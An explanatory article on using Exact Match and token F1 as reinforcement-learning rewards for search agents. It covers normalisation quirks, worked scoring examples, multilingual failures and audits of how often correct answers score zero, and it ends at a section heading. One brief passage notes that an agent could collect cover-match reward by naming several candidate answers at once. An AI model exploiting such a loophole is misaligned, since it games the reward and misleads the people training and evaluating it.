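# Exact Match and F1 as rewards for question-answering agents: how correct answers come to score zero, and what the model learns from it

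## Training question-answering agents with a reward computed from the answer

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes a query, receives some passages, and then either searches again or gives an answer. Researchers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

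The program usually computes the reward by comparing the agent's final answer with an answer string stored alongside the question. The two common comparisons are Exact Match (EM) and token F1. EM gives 1 if the two strings are identical after light clean-up and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how many words the strings share. Both compare words rather than meaning, so a correct answer can receive a reward of zero if it is worded differently from the stored one.

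### One question, from prompt to reward

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models this way in *Search-R1* and printed several of the models' attempts in full. In one, the model had to name the city and state where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born.

The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, any search query and its final answer in separate pairs of tags. When a closing search tag appears, the surrounding software halts the model, sends the query to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the top three passages into the text. In this example, the model first reasoned that it had to find out about the fragrance, and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The results named Britney Spears. The model then searched for her birthplace, and a passage gave it as McComb, Mississippi. That was all it needed, but it ran a third search,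 on McComb itself, before writing "McComb, Mississippi" between the answer tags. The answer was its fourth action, the most the set-up allows.

A program extracts the text between the answer tags, compares it with the stored string, which is also "McComb, Mississippi", and returns 1. It gives no extra credit for the sensible first query and no penalty for the redundant third one. Jin and colleagues left out the small bonus that some other systems give for correct formatting, because their model already followed the format well. They also put the question to a model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine. It took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which scores 0. The training procedure would receive only the score from each attempt.

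The stored string is the *reference answer*; some datasets keep a list of accepted strings for each question. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, searches and answer. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over what it may write. The *verifier* is whatever determines if an answer is correct and so sets the reward, here a few lines of string comparison. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a *false positive* is a wrong answer that it rewards.

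The reward can be wrong for reasons unrelated to wording. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lose reward for correct reasoning, and others that gain it for made-up answers that happen to match the reference. The paper traces both errors to stale or inconsistent data, where the documents the agent can search disagree with the reference answers.

A single number also gives an agent little information about how to search. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents on EM alone and then inspected their searches on seven question-answering benchmarks. In about 23% of rollouts, the smaller of their two models, which has 3 billion parameters, didn't search at all, repeated a query, or wrote a malformed one. Those rollouts ended in an exact match 20% of the time, against 52% for the rest. Hard questions may well cause both the poor searches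 and the wrong answers, so the gap doesn't prove that poor searching leads to wrong answers. Still, the defects show that bad search habits survive training when the reward depends only on the answer.

### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question every rollout may get it, and then there is nothing to learn from it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics, deals with this by comparing rollouts of the same question with each other. The model attempts the question several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the method turns each reward into an *advantage*:

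$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

- $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group (5 in the GRPO runs of Jin and colleagues, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*).
- $r_i$ is the reward of rollout number $i$.
- $\mathrm{mean}$ is the average reward of the group, which serves as the baseline.
- $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far apart they lie.
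- $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$. If it is positive, the update makes that rollout more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

If the verifier accepts two rollouts in a group of four, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones get −1. If the verifier rejected all four, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be 0 and the rewards would not change the model.

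The advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout. If the Curious rollout had been in a GRPO group and had received a positive advantage, its pointless third search would have been reinforced as strongly as its answer. The retrieved passages are exempt because the model didn't write them. When Jin and colleagues removed this exemption, the average EM score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.431 to 0.343. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of the model.

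Jin and colleagues mostly used an older alternative to GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as its baseline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides training methods of this kind by whether they have such a network. In the Search-R1 experiments, GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Both methods compute the reward with the same string comparison, so the reward contains the same mistakes.

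### A reading test becomes a reward

The scoring is much older than these agents. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a reading test for machines, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote questions about it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. A system had to pick out that stretch, so every correct answer was copied from the paragraph. The paper presents this as a benefit because such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. For each question in the development and test sets, other workers supplied at least two additional answers. Systems were scored with EM and F1, using the best match with any of the answers collected for that question.

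Nearly a quarter of human answers failed EM, even though the test's format was supposed to make matching easy. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the references, humans scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches occurred because one person included words that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

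A benchmark may be able to tolerate some correct answers scoring zero, because the ranking of systems can still be sound if they all lose points in roughly the same way. A training reward, however, acts on each answer separately, so the model learns to avoid answers that score zero, even when they are correct.

Two papers from March 2025 trained search agents with the old metrics as rewards. Jin and colleagues used EM as the entire reward. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used token F1, except when an answer shares no words with the reference. In that case, the rollout gets 0.1 if it follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. In both systems, the agent writes its answer freely after reading the passages its queries retrieved, without the restriction that made SQuAD answers easy to compare.

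Chen and colleagues called EM "too strict" for their setting and added a second score to their evaluation from a model judge, a language model that decides whether the answer agrees with the reference. They still computed the training reward by comparing words. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one of their 7-billion-parameter agents scored 40.6% by EM and 60.3% by the judge. The gap of almost 20 points is large, but it is not a count of wrongly rejected answers, because judges make mistakes too.

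Both systems worked well, which shows that a model can learn a good deal from string matching despite its errors. The best 7-billion-parameter agent in *Search-R1* averaged 0.431 EM over seven benchmarks, against 0.304 for the strongest alternative, a model that retrieves passages once and then answers. Chen and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue, a dataset of 19,938 questions. Their better 7-billion-parameter agent reached 47.6% EM on a different benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the best method without training got 27.9%.

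### Why string matching remains in use

Computing the reward from the answer is attractive mainly because it needs no second model. In *DeepSeekMath*, a neural network called a reward model scored the outputs. The team had to train it first and, in one variant, kept retraining it, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to score the updated policy. Jin and colleagues avoided neural reward models because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining the extra model takes more computation and adds complexity. Comparing strings requires no training and is deterministic, so anyone can reproduce the score for a given answer to a given question.

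This reward is also nearly free to compute, which matters in a training run with many answers to score. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on about 20,000 questions, with five rollouts for each, or roughly 100,000 answers in one pass through the data. The run cost $120 to $140 in rented computing. Using a model as the judge would require running it on every one of those answers. The big question-answering datasets also come with reference answers, so no new ones have to be collected.

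Both metrics were still in use in 2026. Jayadas and colleagues trained agents on three rewards: EM alone, F1 alone, and F1 with the 0.1 floor from *ReSearch*. Zhang and colleagues used token F1 with GRPO. To avoid unreliable data, they invented a small world of about 3,600 documents and generated some 41,000 questions from it, so that the documents and the reference answers would agree. This deals with out-of-date references, but an agent can still express a true answer in words that the reference lacks. To evaluate the finished agents, they switched to a model judge with 72 billion parameters.

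*PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps F1, together with a format reward, at the end of each rollout. It trains with PPO and uses a separate model to score each search along the way, so the final answer provides only part of the training signal.

The appendix that contains the Curious rollout also lists failures. In one odd case, the question asks for the title of the debut studio album by the rock band Weezer, the one with "Buddy Holly" and "Undone – The Sweater Song". The reference answer is "The Blue Album". The agent searched once and found a passage about the band's self-titled debut, "often referred to as" The Blue Album. It correctly reasoned that this was the album in question and answered "Weezer".

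"Weezer" is the album's title, and "The Blue Album" is a nickname. Jin and colleagues nevertheless list the case as failed, under a caption about agents that cannot break down a complex problem and are misled by irrelevant passages. The example comes from evaluation, but the same answer during training would have been compared in the same way and earned 0. Token F1 would also have been 0, since the two names have no word in common. With the floor that Chen and colleagues used, a well-formatted rollout with this answer would have earned 0.1, the same as one that named another band's album.

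## How Exact Match and F1 score an answer, and which correct answers get zero

Before comparing an answer like "Weezer" with its reference, the program normalises both strings so that a capital letter or a full stop doesn't affect the reward. Many other harmless differences remain, and these determine which correct answers get zero.

Suppose a dataset contains the question "Which country won the 2014 men's football World Cup?" and has a single reference answer for it, "Germany".

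### Cleaning up the strings

Most implementations follow the evaluation script released with SQuAD. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy that applies four steps in this order:

1. Change every letter to lowercase.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Take out the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Collapse each run of spaces into one and trim the ends.

Lowercasing an answer and removing its punctuation and articles turns "Germany", "germany." and "The GERMANY!" into "germany". Ten years after SQuAD, these steps are still standard. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists them for its evaluation on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation. AgentFly's *Question Answering Rewards*, the documentation of a library for training agents, lists them for a reward function.

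Deleting punctuation joins the text on either side of it. "Germany's" becomes "germanys", which is a different word from "germany". "3.5" becomes "35", so EM treats the two numbers as equal. The script removes only the marks in Python's built-in punctuation list, which covers those on an ordinary English keyboard. A season written "2014-15" with a hyphen becomes "201415", while "2014–15" with a dash is unchanged, so the two no longer match.

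Removing articles can also cause errors. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, reports that the script turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so EM accepts "vitamin" when the reference answer is "vitamin A". Of the benchmark's 911 reference answers, 67 contain a standalone "a". The paper describes F1 as essentially unaffected because both strings lose the same word, but F1 would also give this incorrect answer a score of 1.

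TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, has its own official scoring script. The copy distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project, replaces punctuation with spaces instead of deleting it, including the curly quotation marks that the SQuAD script leaves in place. "Germany's" therefore becomes "germany s", two words, one of which matches the reference.

### Exact Match, token F1 and cover match

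EM checks if the cleaned answer equals any cleaned reference answer. Write $N$ for normalisation, $c$ for the model's answer and $A$ for the set of reference answers:

$$\mathrm{EM}(c, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(c) = N(a) \text{ for some } a \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 splits both cleaned strings at the spaces and counts the words they share:

$$P = \frac{m}{|c|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|a|}, \qquad F_1(c, a) = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2m}{|c| + |a|}$$

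- $m$ is the number of shared words. If it is 0, the script sets F1 to 0.
- $|c|$ and $|a|$ are the numbers of words in the model's answer and in the reference answer.
- $P$, the precision, is the share of the model's words that the reference contains.
- $R$, the recall, is the share of the reference's words that the model produced.

"Federal Republic of Germany" has four words, and one of them is in the reference. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. The quickest way to compute F1 by hand is the form on the far right, which divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both strings.

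If a question has several reference answers, the script computes the score against each of them and keeps the highest:

$$F_1(c, A) = \max_{a \in A} F_1(c, a)$$

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) gives the same definitions but makes the rule for splitting text into words an explicit part of F1. The rule greatly changes scores for Chinese, though specifying it seems unnecessary for English.

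Cover match is more lenient. It gives 1 if a cleaned reference answer appears anywhere inside the cleaned answer:

$$\mathrm{Cover}(c, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(a) \text{ is a substring of } N(c) \text{ for some } a \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the SQuAD clean-up, answers to the World Cup question score as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | EM | Token F1 | Cover match |
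|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The winner was Germany | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Federal Republic of Germany | yes | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Germany's national team | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deutschland | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 德国 ("Germany" in Chinese) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West Germany | no | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Argentina | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"West Germany" is a wrong answer, because West Germany ceased to exist as a separate state in 1990 and can't have won anything in 2014. It still gets an F1 of 0.67, higher than the country's full official name, because it contains fewer extra words. "Not Germany" would get the same score. EM gives both wrong answers 0, but it does the same to everything except the exact string, so the correct answer "Deutschland" scores no higher than "Argentina".

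Cover match looks best in the table and is useful for long answers, but wrong answers can easily satisfy it by accident. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used it to score chatbots that reply in full sentences, where EM would reject nearly every answer. FlexRAG, a toolkit for question answering with retrieval, checks for matching characters rather than whole words, so the answer "Somalia" matches the reference answer "Mali". An agent could also get the reward by naming several countries. "Germany or Argentina" scores 1 on cover match, 0.5 on F1 and 0 on EM.

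The obvious way to make EM less strict is to list more reference answers. TriviaQA does this, and its script compares each answer with a stored list of aliases. Because of the maximum rule, adding an alias can never lower a score, but it can also raise the scores of wrong answers. If the dataset added "Federal Republic of Germany" to the list, the F1 of that answer would rise from 0.4 to 1. The F1 of "Federal Republic of Nigeria", which has no word in common with "Germany", would rise from 0 to 0.75.

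### Answers in another language or script

"Deutschland", "Allemagne" and "Alemania" all mean Germany, but none of them shares a word with the English name, so all three string scores are 0. The clean-up can't change this.

It is debatable whether a reward should accept "Deutschland" after an English question. The user may want an English reply, and a developer could reasonably want to discourage switching languages. But the right country named in German gets the same zero as a wrong country, so the model gets no credit for its research.

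The opposite can also happen, when the model answers in the question's language but the reference answer is in another. In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) translated HotpotQA questions and answers into many languages, then audited a sample of 460 reference answers from each of two versions. They found that 116 answers in the first sample and 179 in the second were exact copies of the English. Many copies were fine, since names, formulas and acronyms often stay the same across languages, but others were ordinary phrases that the translation had missed. A model that answers a Thai question in Thai will score 0 if the reference answer is still in English.

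Even after translation, a correct name may not match the reference answer. Barati and colleagues point out that translators may transliterate a name (respell it in another alphabet) in more than one way, and that aliases may not survive the normalisation that EM applies. "Kyiv" scored against "Kiev" gets 0 on both EM and F1, although both name the same city. The SQuAD script also keeps accents, so "Malmö" against "Malmo" gets 0 on both, and "São Paulo" against "Sao Paulo" gets an F1 of 0.5 because only "Paulo" matches.

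The script also removes only English articles. The answer "the Netherlands" therefore matches "Netherlands" exactly, but the German "die Niederlande" gets EM 0 and F1 0.67 against "Niederlande". French answers score lower still when the article attaches to the noun with an apostrophe. The script deletes the apostrophe in "l'Allemagne", and the resulting "lallemagne" gets 0 on both metrics against "Allemagne".

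#### Text without spaces

Chinese and Japanese are normally written without spaces between words. F1 splits answers at spaces, so it treats an entire Chinese answer as one word and, like EM, gives no partial credit. If the reference is "德国" (Germany) and the model answers "德国队" (the German team), F1 is 0, whereas in English the answer "Germany team" would get 0.67 against the reference "Germany".

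*M2QA* (Engländer, Sterz and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes, using the SQuAD metrics to evaluate several language models on a reading test in German, Turkish and Chinese with three kinds of text. On the answerable questions about Chinese creative writing, which had no spaces, the model Aya 23 scored 35.44 on both EM and F1. On Chinese product reviews it scored 26.74 on both. When the researchers split the text into words with a segmentation program and recomputed F1 for the same answers, it rose to 50.30 on creative writing and 40.64 on product reviews. The Chinese news texts did contain spaces, and F1 on them was well above EM even before segmentation.

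The missing spaces also made the models look worse at Chinese than they were. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1 F1 on the answerable German questions but only 29.7 on the Chinese ones, which rose to 46.0 after segmentation. Its EM scores were almost equal, at 28.1 for German and 27.2 for Chinese. Engländer and colleagues were evaluating finished models, but F1 would be calculated the same way in training. A developer who chose F1 to give partial credit would be training with EM on Chinese answers without spaces.

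#### What multilingual normalisers repair

Some benchmarks have fixed some of these problems. *MLQA* (2019) is a reading test in seven languages: English, Arabic, German, Vietnamese, Spanish, Simplified Chinese and Hindi. Its evaluation code (copy on uithub) takes the language as an input and uses it to decide which articles to remove. It also recognises all punctuation in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, so a Chinese full stop no longer prevents a match. It splits text at spaces in six of the languages and treats each Chinese character as a separate token.

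With that change, "德国队" against "德国" gets an F1 of 0.8. But splitting by character also gives credit to some wrong answers. The Chinese name for France, "法国", shares its second character, meaning "country", with "德国", so a model that named France as the 2014 champion would get 0.5 under character F1 instead of 0. Word segmentation avoids this because each country's name is one word, but the score then depends on where the segmentation program splits the text.

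Barati and colleagues remove English articles only from English answers and compute F1 over characters for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They also apply NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that converts variant forms of a character to a common one. After this step, a full-width "２" matches an ordinary "2", and an "ö" encoded as one character matches an identical-looking "ö" encoded as an "o" plus two dots. "Malmö" still doesn't match "Malmo", because NFKC keeps the dots.

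None of these normalisers can match "Deutschland" to "Germany", so accepting both requires a reference answer in each language. Barati and colleagues describe MKQA, a dataset with aligned answers to 10,000 questions in 26 languages. If a training set listed all the versions as references, the maximum rule would accept a correct answer in any of those languages, provided that the model used the listed form of the name.

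### Different words for the same answer

A model that answers in the right language can still word its answer differently from the reference. Wang, Cheng and colleagues give the example of Lionel Messi, whom a model might also call "Lionel Andrés Messi", "Messi" or "Leo Messi". EM gives all three 0, while token F1 gives them 0.8, 0.67 and 0.5. Cover match is more lenient in other cases, but it also rejects all three because none contains the exact sequence "lionel messi", not even the full name, where "Andrés" separates the two words.

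An alias list solves this if somebody has thought of the alias. For a TriviaQA question about which royal palace Henry VIII was born in, the list includes both "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia", two names for the same building. If the list had contained only "Greenwich Palace", the answer "Palace of Placentia" would have scored 0 on EM and 0.4 on F1, because the two names share only the word "palace".

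Synonyms are harder to list in advance. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared token F1 with the verdicts of a model judge on 1,176 pairs of questions and answers, and printed examples of both kinds of error. These answers had an F1 of 0.00 even though the judge accepted them:

- "Through advertisements", where the reference was "a commercial". The question was how Dunkin' Donuts helped.
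- "Trojans", where the reference was "the Trojan side". The question was who Ares sided with.
- "Boycott", where the reference was "their nations boycotted games". The question was why some athletes won no Soviet medals in 1984.
- "Autocrat", where the reference was "one person". The question was who makes decisions in an autocracy.

"Trojans" and "Boycott" fail because of a word ending. The normaliser doesn't reduce words to their stems, so "trojan" matches "trojans" no better than it matches "greek". "Autocrat" is more doubtful because, although true, it comes close to repeating the question, and a strict human marker might reject it. The judge's verdict is the only evidence that the answer was correct, so examples like this one show that two graders disagree more than they show that F1 is wrong.

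A correct answer whose level of detail differs from the reference answer's gets zero under EM, and under F1 it can score lower than a wrong answer. One question in Natural Questions, a dataset built from real Google searches, asks when the first tourist travelled into space, and the reference answer is "April 28, 2001". The answer "2001" is arguably correct, but it scores 0 under EM and 0.5 under F1. The answer "April 29, 2001" is wrong, but it scores 0.67 under F1.

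Extra detail also lowers the reward, as it did with "Federal Republic of Germany". Some implementations are stricter for yes-or-no questions. AgentFly returns 0 on every metric unless a yes-or-no answer matches the reference exactly, so "Yes, it was" scores 0 against "yes", while the plain formula would give it an F1 of 0.5. This rule prevents an answer from getting partial credit for containing "yes" or "no" when it means the opposite.

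### Numbers, dates, units and missing tags

Digits and number words never match. Wan and colleagues found that the answer "Second" to a question asking which stanza got an F1 of 0.00 because the reference was "2". According to the *Results Format Overview* for VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, its evaluation code converts number words to digits, keeps the full stop in a decimal number, and drops a comma between digits, so that "100,978" becomes "100978". "Two" would then match "2", but "Second" might still fail because it is an ordinal.

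Units raise a similar problem. "1472 km" and "1472 kilometres" share the number but not the unit, so F1 is 0.5 and EM is 0. If the model converts the distance and answers "915 miles", both metrics are 0. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a page in a reinforcement learning toolkit's documentation, recommends comparing the cleaned strings of numerical answers first and, if they differ, parsing both as numbers and accepting a small difference. This check would match "0.5" with "0.50", which the SQuAD script would turn into "05" and "050". Converting kilometres into miles would need a further rule.

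A correct date can score zero because of its format. If the reference answer is "April 28, 2001", the answer "28 April 2001" has an EM of 0 but an F1 of 1, because F1 ignores word order. The answer "28/04/2001" has an F1 of 0 with the SQuAD script, which deletes the slashes and leaves one number, "28042001".

Because F1 counts matching words without regard to meaning, it can also give wrong answers high scores. It weights every word equally, but one wrong word can make a whole date or name wrong. In the examples that Wan and colleagues printed, the reference for a composer's birthday was "2 June 1943" and the model answered "June 3, 1943". Two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67. Another answer got the day and month of a director's birth right but gave the year as 1909 instead of 1911, and it also scored 0.67. So did an answer that named the illustrator of an Oz book as Laurel McGraw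 Wagner instead of Lauren McGraw Wagner. Two incorrect mathematical expressions scored higher, at 0.86 and 0.82.

Sometimes the reference answer is misspelled or badly formatted. In examples from Wan and colleagues, the reference was "eddieredmayne" when the model answered "Eddie Redmayne", and "akele" when the model answered "Akela". In another case, the reference was "D", apparently the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the model answered 4, the number that option stood for. All three answers got an F1 of 0.00. A better-trained model would have given the same answers unless it guessed the mistake in the dataset.

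The scoring program also has to find the final answer in the model's output before it can compare it with the reference answer, and if it finds none, the score is 0. Jayadas and colleagues read the last answer block in each rollout and end a rollout at 8,192 tokens. A model that has found Germany but reaches the limit before it closes its answer block gets 0 from their plain EM and F1 rewards. In their training logs, the share of rollouts cut off at the limit and the share without a valid answer had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so most of the missing answers probably came from reaching the token limit rather than leaving out the tags.

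Other programs search for a label. *BOS Summary* takes the text that follows "Answer:". A model that reasons in German may write "Antwort: Germany", and a program that searches only for the English label would miss the answer, even though it is correct and in the expected language. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* avoids this by searching for a long list of labels, including the German "Antwort", the Chinese "答案" and the Swahili "Jibu". This only helps the program find the answer, so if the text after the label is "Deutschland", it still fails to match "Germany".

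### One comma, two rewards

Some of the zeros that Wan and colleagues printed seem inconsistent with their definition of normalisation, which is lowercasing the text and removing punctuation. For a question about the population of an island, the reference was "56000" and the model answered "56,000". Removing the comma makes the strings identical, so F1 should be 1, but the printed score is 0.00.

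The most likely explanation is that their code replaced the comma with a space, as the TriviaQA script does. "56,000" then becomes "56 000", two words, neither of which matches "56000". Their definition doesn't mention a space, so this is an inference from the scores. One could test this on other examples by computing the scores that the SQuAD script, which deletes punctuation, would have given.

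| Reference answer | Model's answer | F1 printed by Wan and colleagues | F1 if punctuation is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56000 | 56,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2732 | 2,732 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2ℤ | ℤ₂ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Second | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only code that replaces punctuation with spaces fits every row. Leaving punctuation alone would also produce the three zeros with commas, but not the F1 of 1.00 printed for 2ℤ and ℤ₂. These are different mathematical objects, the even integers and the integers modulo 2, and the model wrote them in the typesetting language LaTeX, roughly as `2\mathbb{Z}` and `\mathbb{Z}_2`. With spaces in place of the punctuation, they become "2 mathbb z" and "mathbb z 2". F1 ignores word order, so these score 1.00. If the code deleted the punctuation or left it in, each expression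 would be a single word, the two words would differ, and F1 would be 0.

The same correct answer, "56,000", can earn the full reward or none, depending on whether one line of code deletes punctuation or replaces it with spaces. Most papers describe that line only as "removing punctuation". Deleting punctuation turns "56,000" into "56000", but it also turns "Germany's" into "Germanys", which no longer matches "Germany". Replacing punctuation with spaces keeps "Germany" as a separate word but splits "56,000" in two. The VQA rule avoids the problem with numbers by replacing most punctuation with spaces and deleting only the commas between digits.

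Implementations also differ in how they count repeated words. The SQuAD script matches each word in the reference at most once, so if the reference is "Germany", the answer "Germany Germany Germany" has a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets of words, which ignore repetition, so the same answer gets an F1 of 1.

Even a reward's description and its code can differ. AgentFly has a version of its F1 reward for agents that must use a tool before answering. According to the description, the reward is 0 if the agent used no tool, 0.1 if it used one and answered incorrectly, and 1 if it used one and answered correctly. The code printed below returns the F1 score once the agent has used a tool. An agent that searched and then answered "West Germany" would earn 0.1 under the description but 0.67 under the code.

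## How often correct answers are rejected: audits of fixed answers

Audits measure how often string metrics reject correct answers. Researchers collect a set of answers once, score them with a string metric, and ask people or a model judge which answers were correct. The reported rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because of real differences and partly because audits divide by different totals.

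### The same mistakes, divided by two different totals

Suppose an audit has counted three groups of answers:

- $a$ is the number of correct answers that EM accepted.
- $b$ is the number of correct answers that EM rejected.
- $c$ is the number of wrong answers that EM rejected.

The mistakes are the $b$ answers. An audit can report them as a share of everything EM rejected, or as a share of everything that was correct:

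$$\text{mistaken share of rejections} = \frac{b}{b+c}, \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of what language models know, EM rejected an estimated 80% of the correct answers to one type of factual question, although only 0.9% of the answers it rejected were correct. The data contained 669 exact matches, 2,887 other answers that a model judge accepted, and 311,324 that the judge also rejected. The researchers checked 135 of the 2,887 by hand and found 129 correct, which suggests about 2,757 correct answers in that group. The 0.9% is so low because nearly every answer in the collection was wrong and easy to reject. Both percentages assume that the judge rejected no correct answers, and even a small error rate across 311,324 rejections would raise them.

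Several of the best-known audits report only the share of rejected answers that were correct. For a reward, the false-negative rate is more useful, because it is the chance that a correct answer scores zero.

### English reading tests and open questions

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* collected 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD answers that EM had rejected. Raters saw the question, the passage, one reference answer and the system's answer. They counted the two answers as equivalent if the system's answer kept all the important information and added nothing misleading or superfluous. 55% of the pairs met this standard. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed over 88% of the time.

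The 55% is a share of pairs, not the share of rejected answers that were correct. The team compared each rejected answer with every reference for its question, so the 4,369 rejected answers in the development set produced 8,565 pairs. An answer that means the same as one reference but not another adds one equivalent pair and one non-equivalent pair. The 55% also doesn't measure the false-negative rate, because the ratings leave out the answers EM accepted.

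The ratings also weaken the idea that F1 gives sensible partial credit. The ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent pairs was similar at every F1 above zero, so an answer that scored 0.6 was not much more likely to be right than one that scored 0.3.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, audited whole answers instead of pairs. They collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions in which the system isn't given a passage. Two of the paper's authors marked the answers without knowing which system had produced each one or which were references, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), which a third person settled. That much disagreement on short factual questions limits how precise any audit of this kind can be.

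The paper reports EM scores alongside human scores, and both rates are calculated from these by subtraction. The table shows four of the systems. DPR copies its answer from a retrieved passage, EMDR² is trained to retrieve and answer jointly, and InstructGPT is a language model that answered without retrieving passages.

| System | EM score | Human score | False-negative rate of EM | Mistaken share of rejections |
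|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% | 24% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% | 43% |
| InstructGPT, shown 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% | 63% |
| InstructGPT, shown none | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% | 67% |

The two InstructGPT rows are the most informative because they use the same model. Without examples, it tended to write long statements, and EM rejected 82% of its correct answers. With 64 sample questions and answers to imitate, the rejection rate fell to 55%, although the model's score from human judges rose by only about four points. EM therefore has no single false-negative rate, because the rate depends heavily on how a model has learned to phrase its answers.

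EM can also rank systems wrongly. EMDR² came first under EM, while human judges preferred InstructGPT prompted with examples. Across the 12 systems, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the human marks was only 0.23 for EM and 0.37 for F1.

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that EM had rejected by cause:

- 50.3% meant the same as the reference but used different words. The commonest forms were a few extra or missing words (11.4% of all failures), the reference inside a longer explanation (10.1%), and another version of a name (9.3%).
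- 20.6% answered questions with several acceptable answers, of which the dataset listed only some.
- 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, such as a year in place of a full date.
- 14% came from faulty data, where the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

About a third of the failures come from the dataset rather than the string comparison. Better normalisation can't supply missing reference answers. When the researchers used GPT-4 to judge answers by meaning, it still rejected 137 of the 493, and it did little better than EM where the data were faulty.

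More flexible references may reject fewer correct answers because of their wording. The same team marked 1,872 answers to CuratedTREC, an older set of 444 questions whose references are patterns that each match many strings. Human marking raised the average score by 9.9 points on CuratedTREC, compared with 24 points on NQ-open. The questions and the mix of systems also differ, so the patterns may not explain the whole gap.

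#### Newer models, same metrics

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, repeated the exercise with eight newer models on four datasets, including HotpotQA. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers, one person per answer. Their marks had a correlation of 0.22 with EM, 0.40 with F1, and 0.85 with the best model judge.

The correlation for EM is probably too low. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight models, had no exact matches in the marked sample, although it scored 61.0% EM on one of the four datasets and 34.2% on another. A random sample is very unlikely to produce that result. The marked questions seem to be ones this model had failed under EM, which would make EM look worse than it is. The same selection could explain why the team had to discard 39 of its 200 questions for having a wrong reference answer.

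Their larger comparison doesn't have this problem. It used a judge on about 1,000 questions per dataset and counted every exact match as correct. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4% by EM and 88.7% with the judge, so EM rejected 36% of the answers that counted as correct. Mixtral 8x7B did almost as well with the judge, at 84.6%, but scored only 7.1% by EM, a false-negative rate of 92%.

### Mathematics: 226,000 rejected answers

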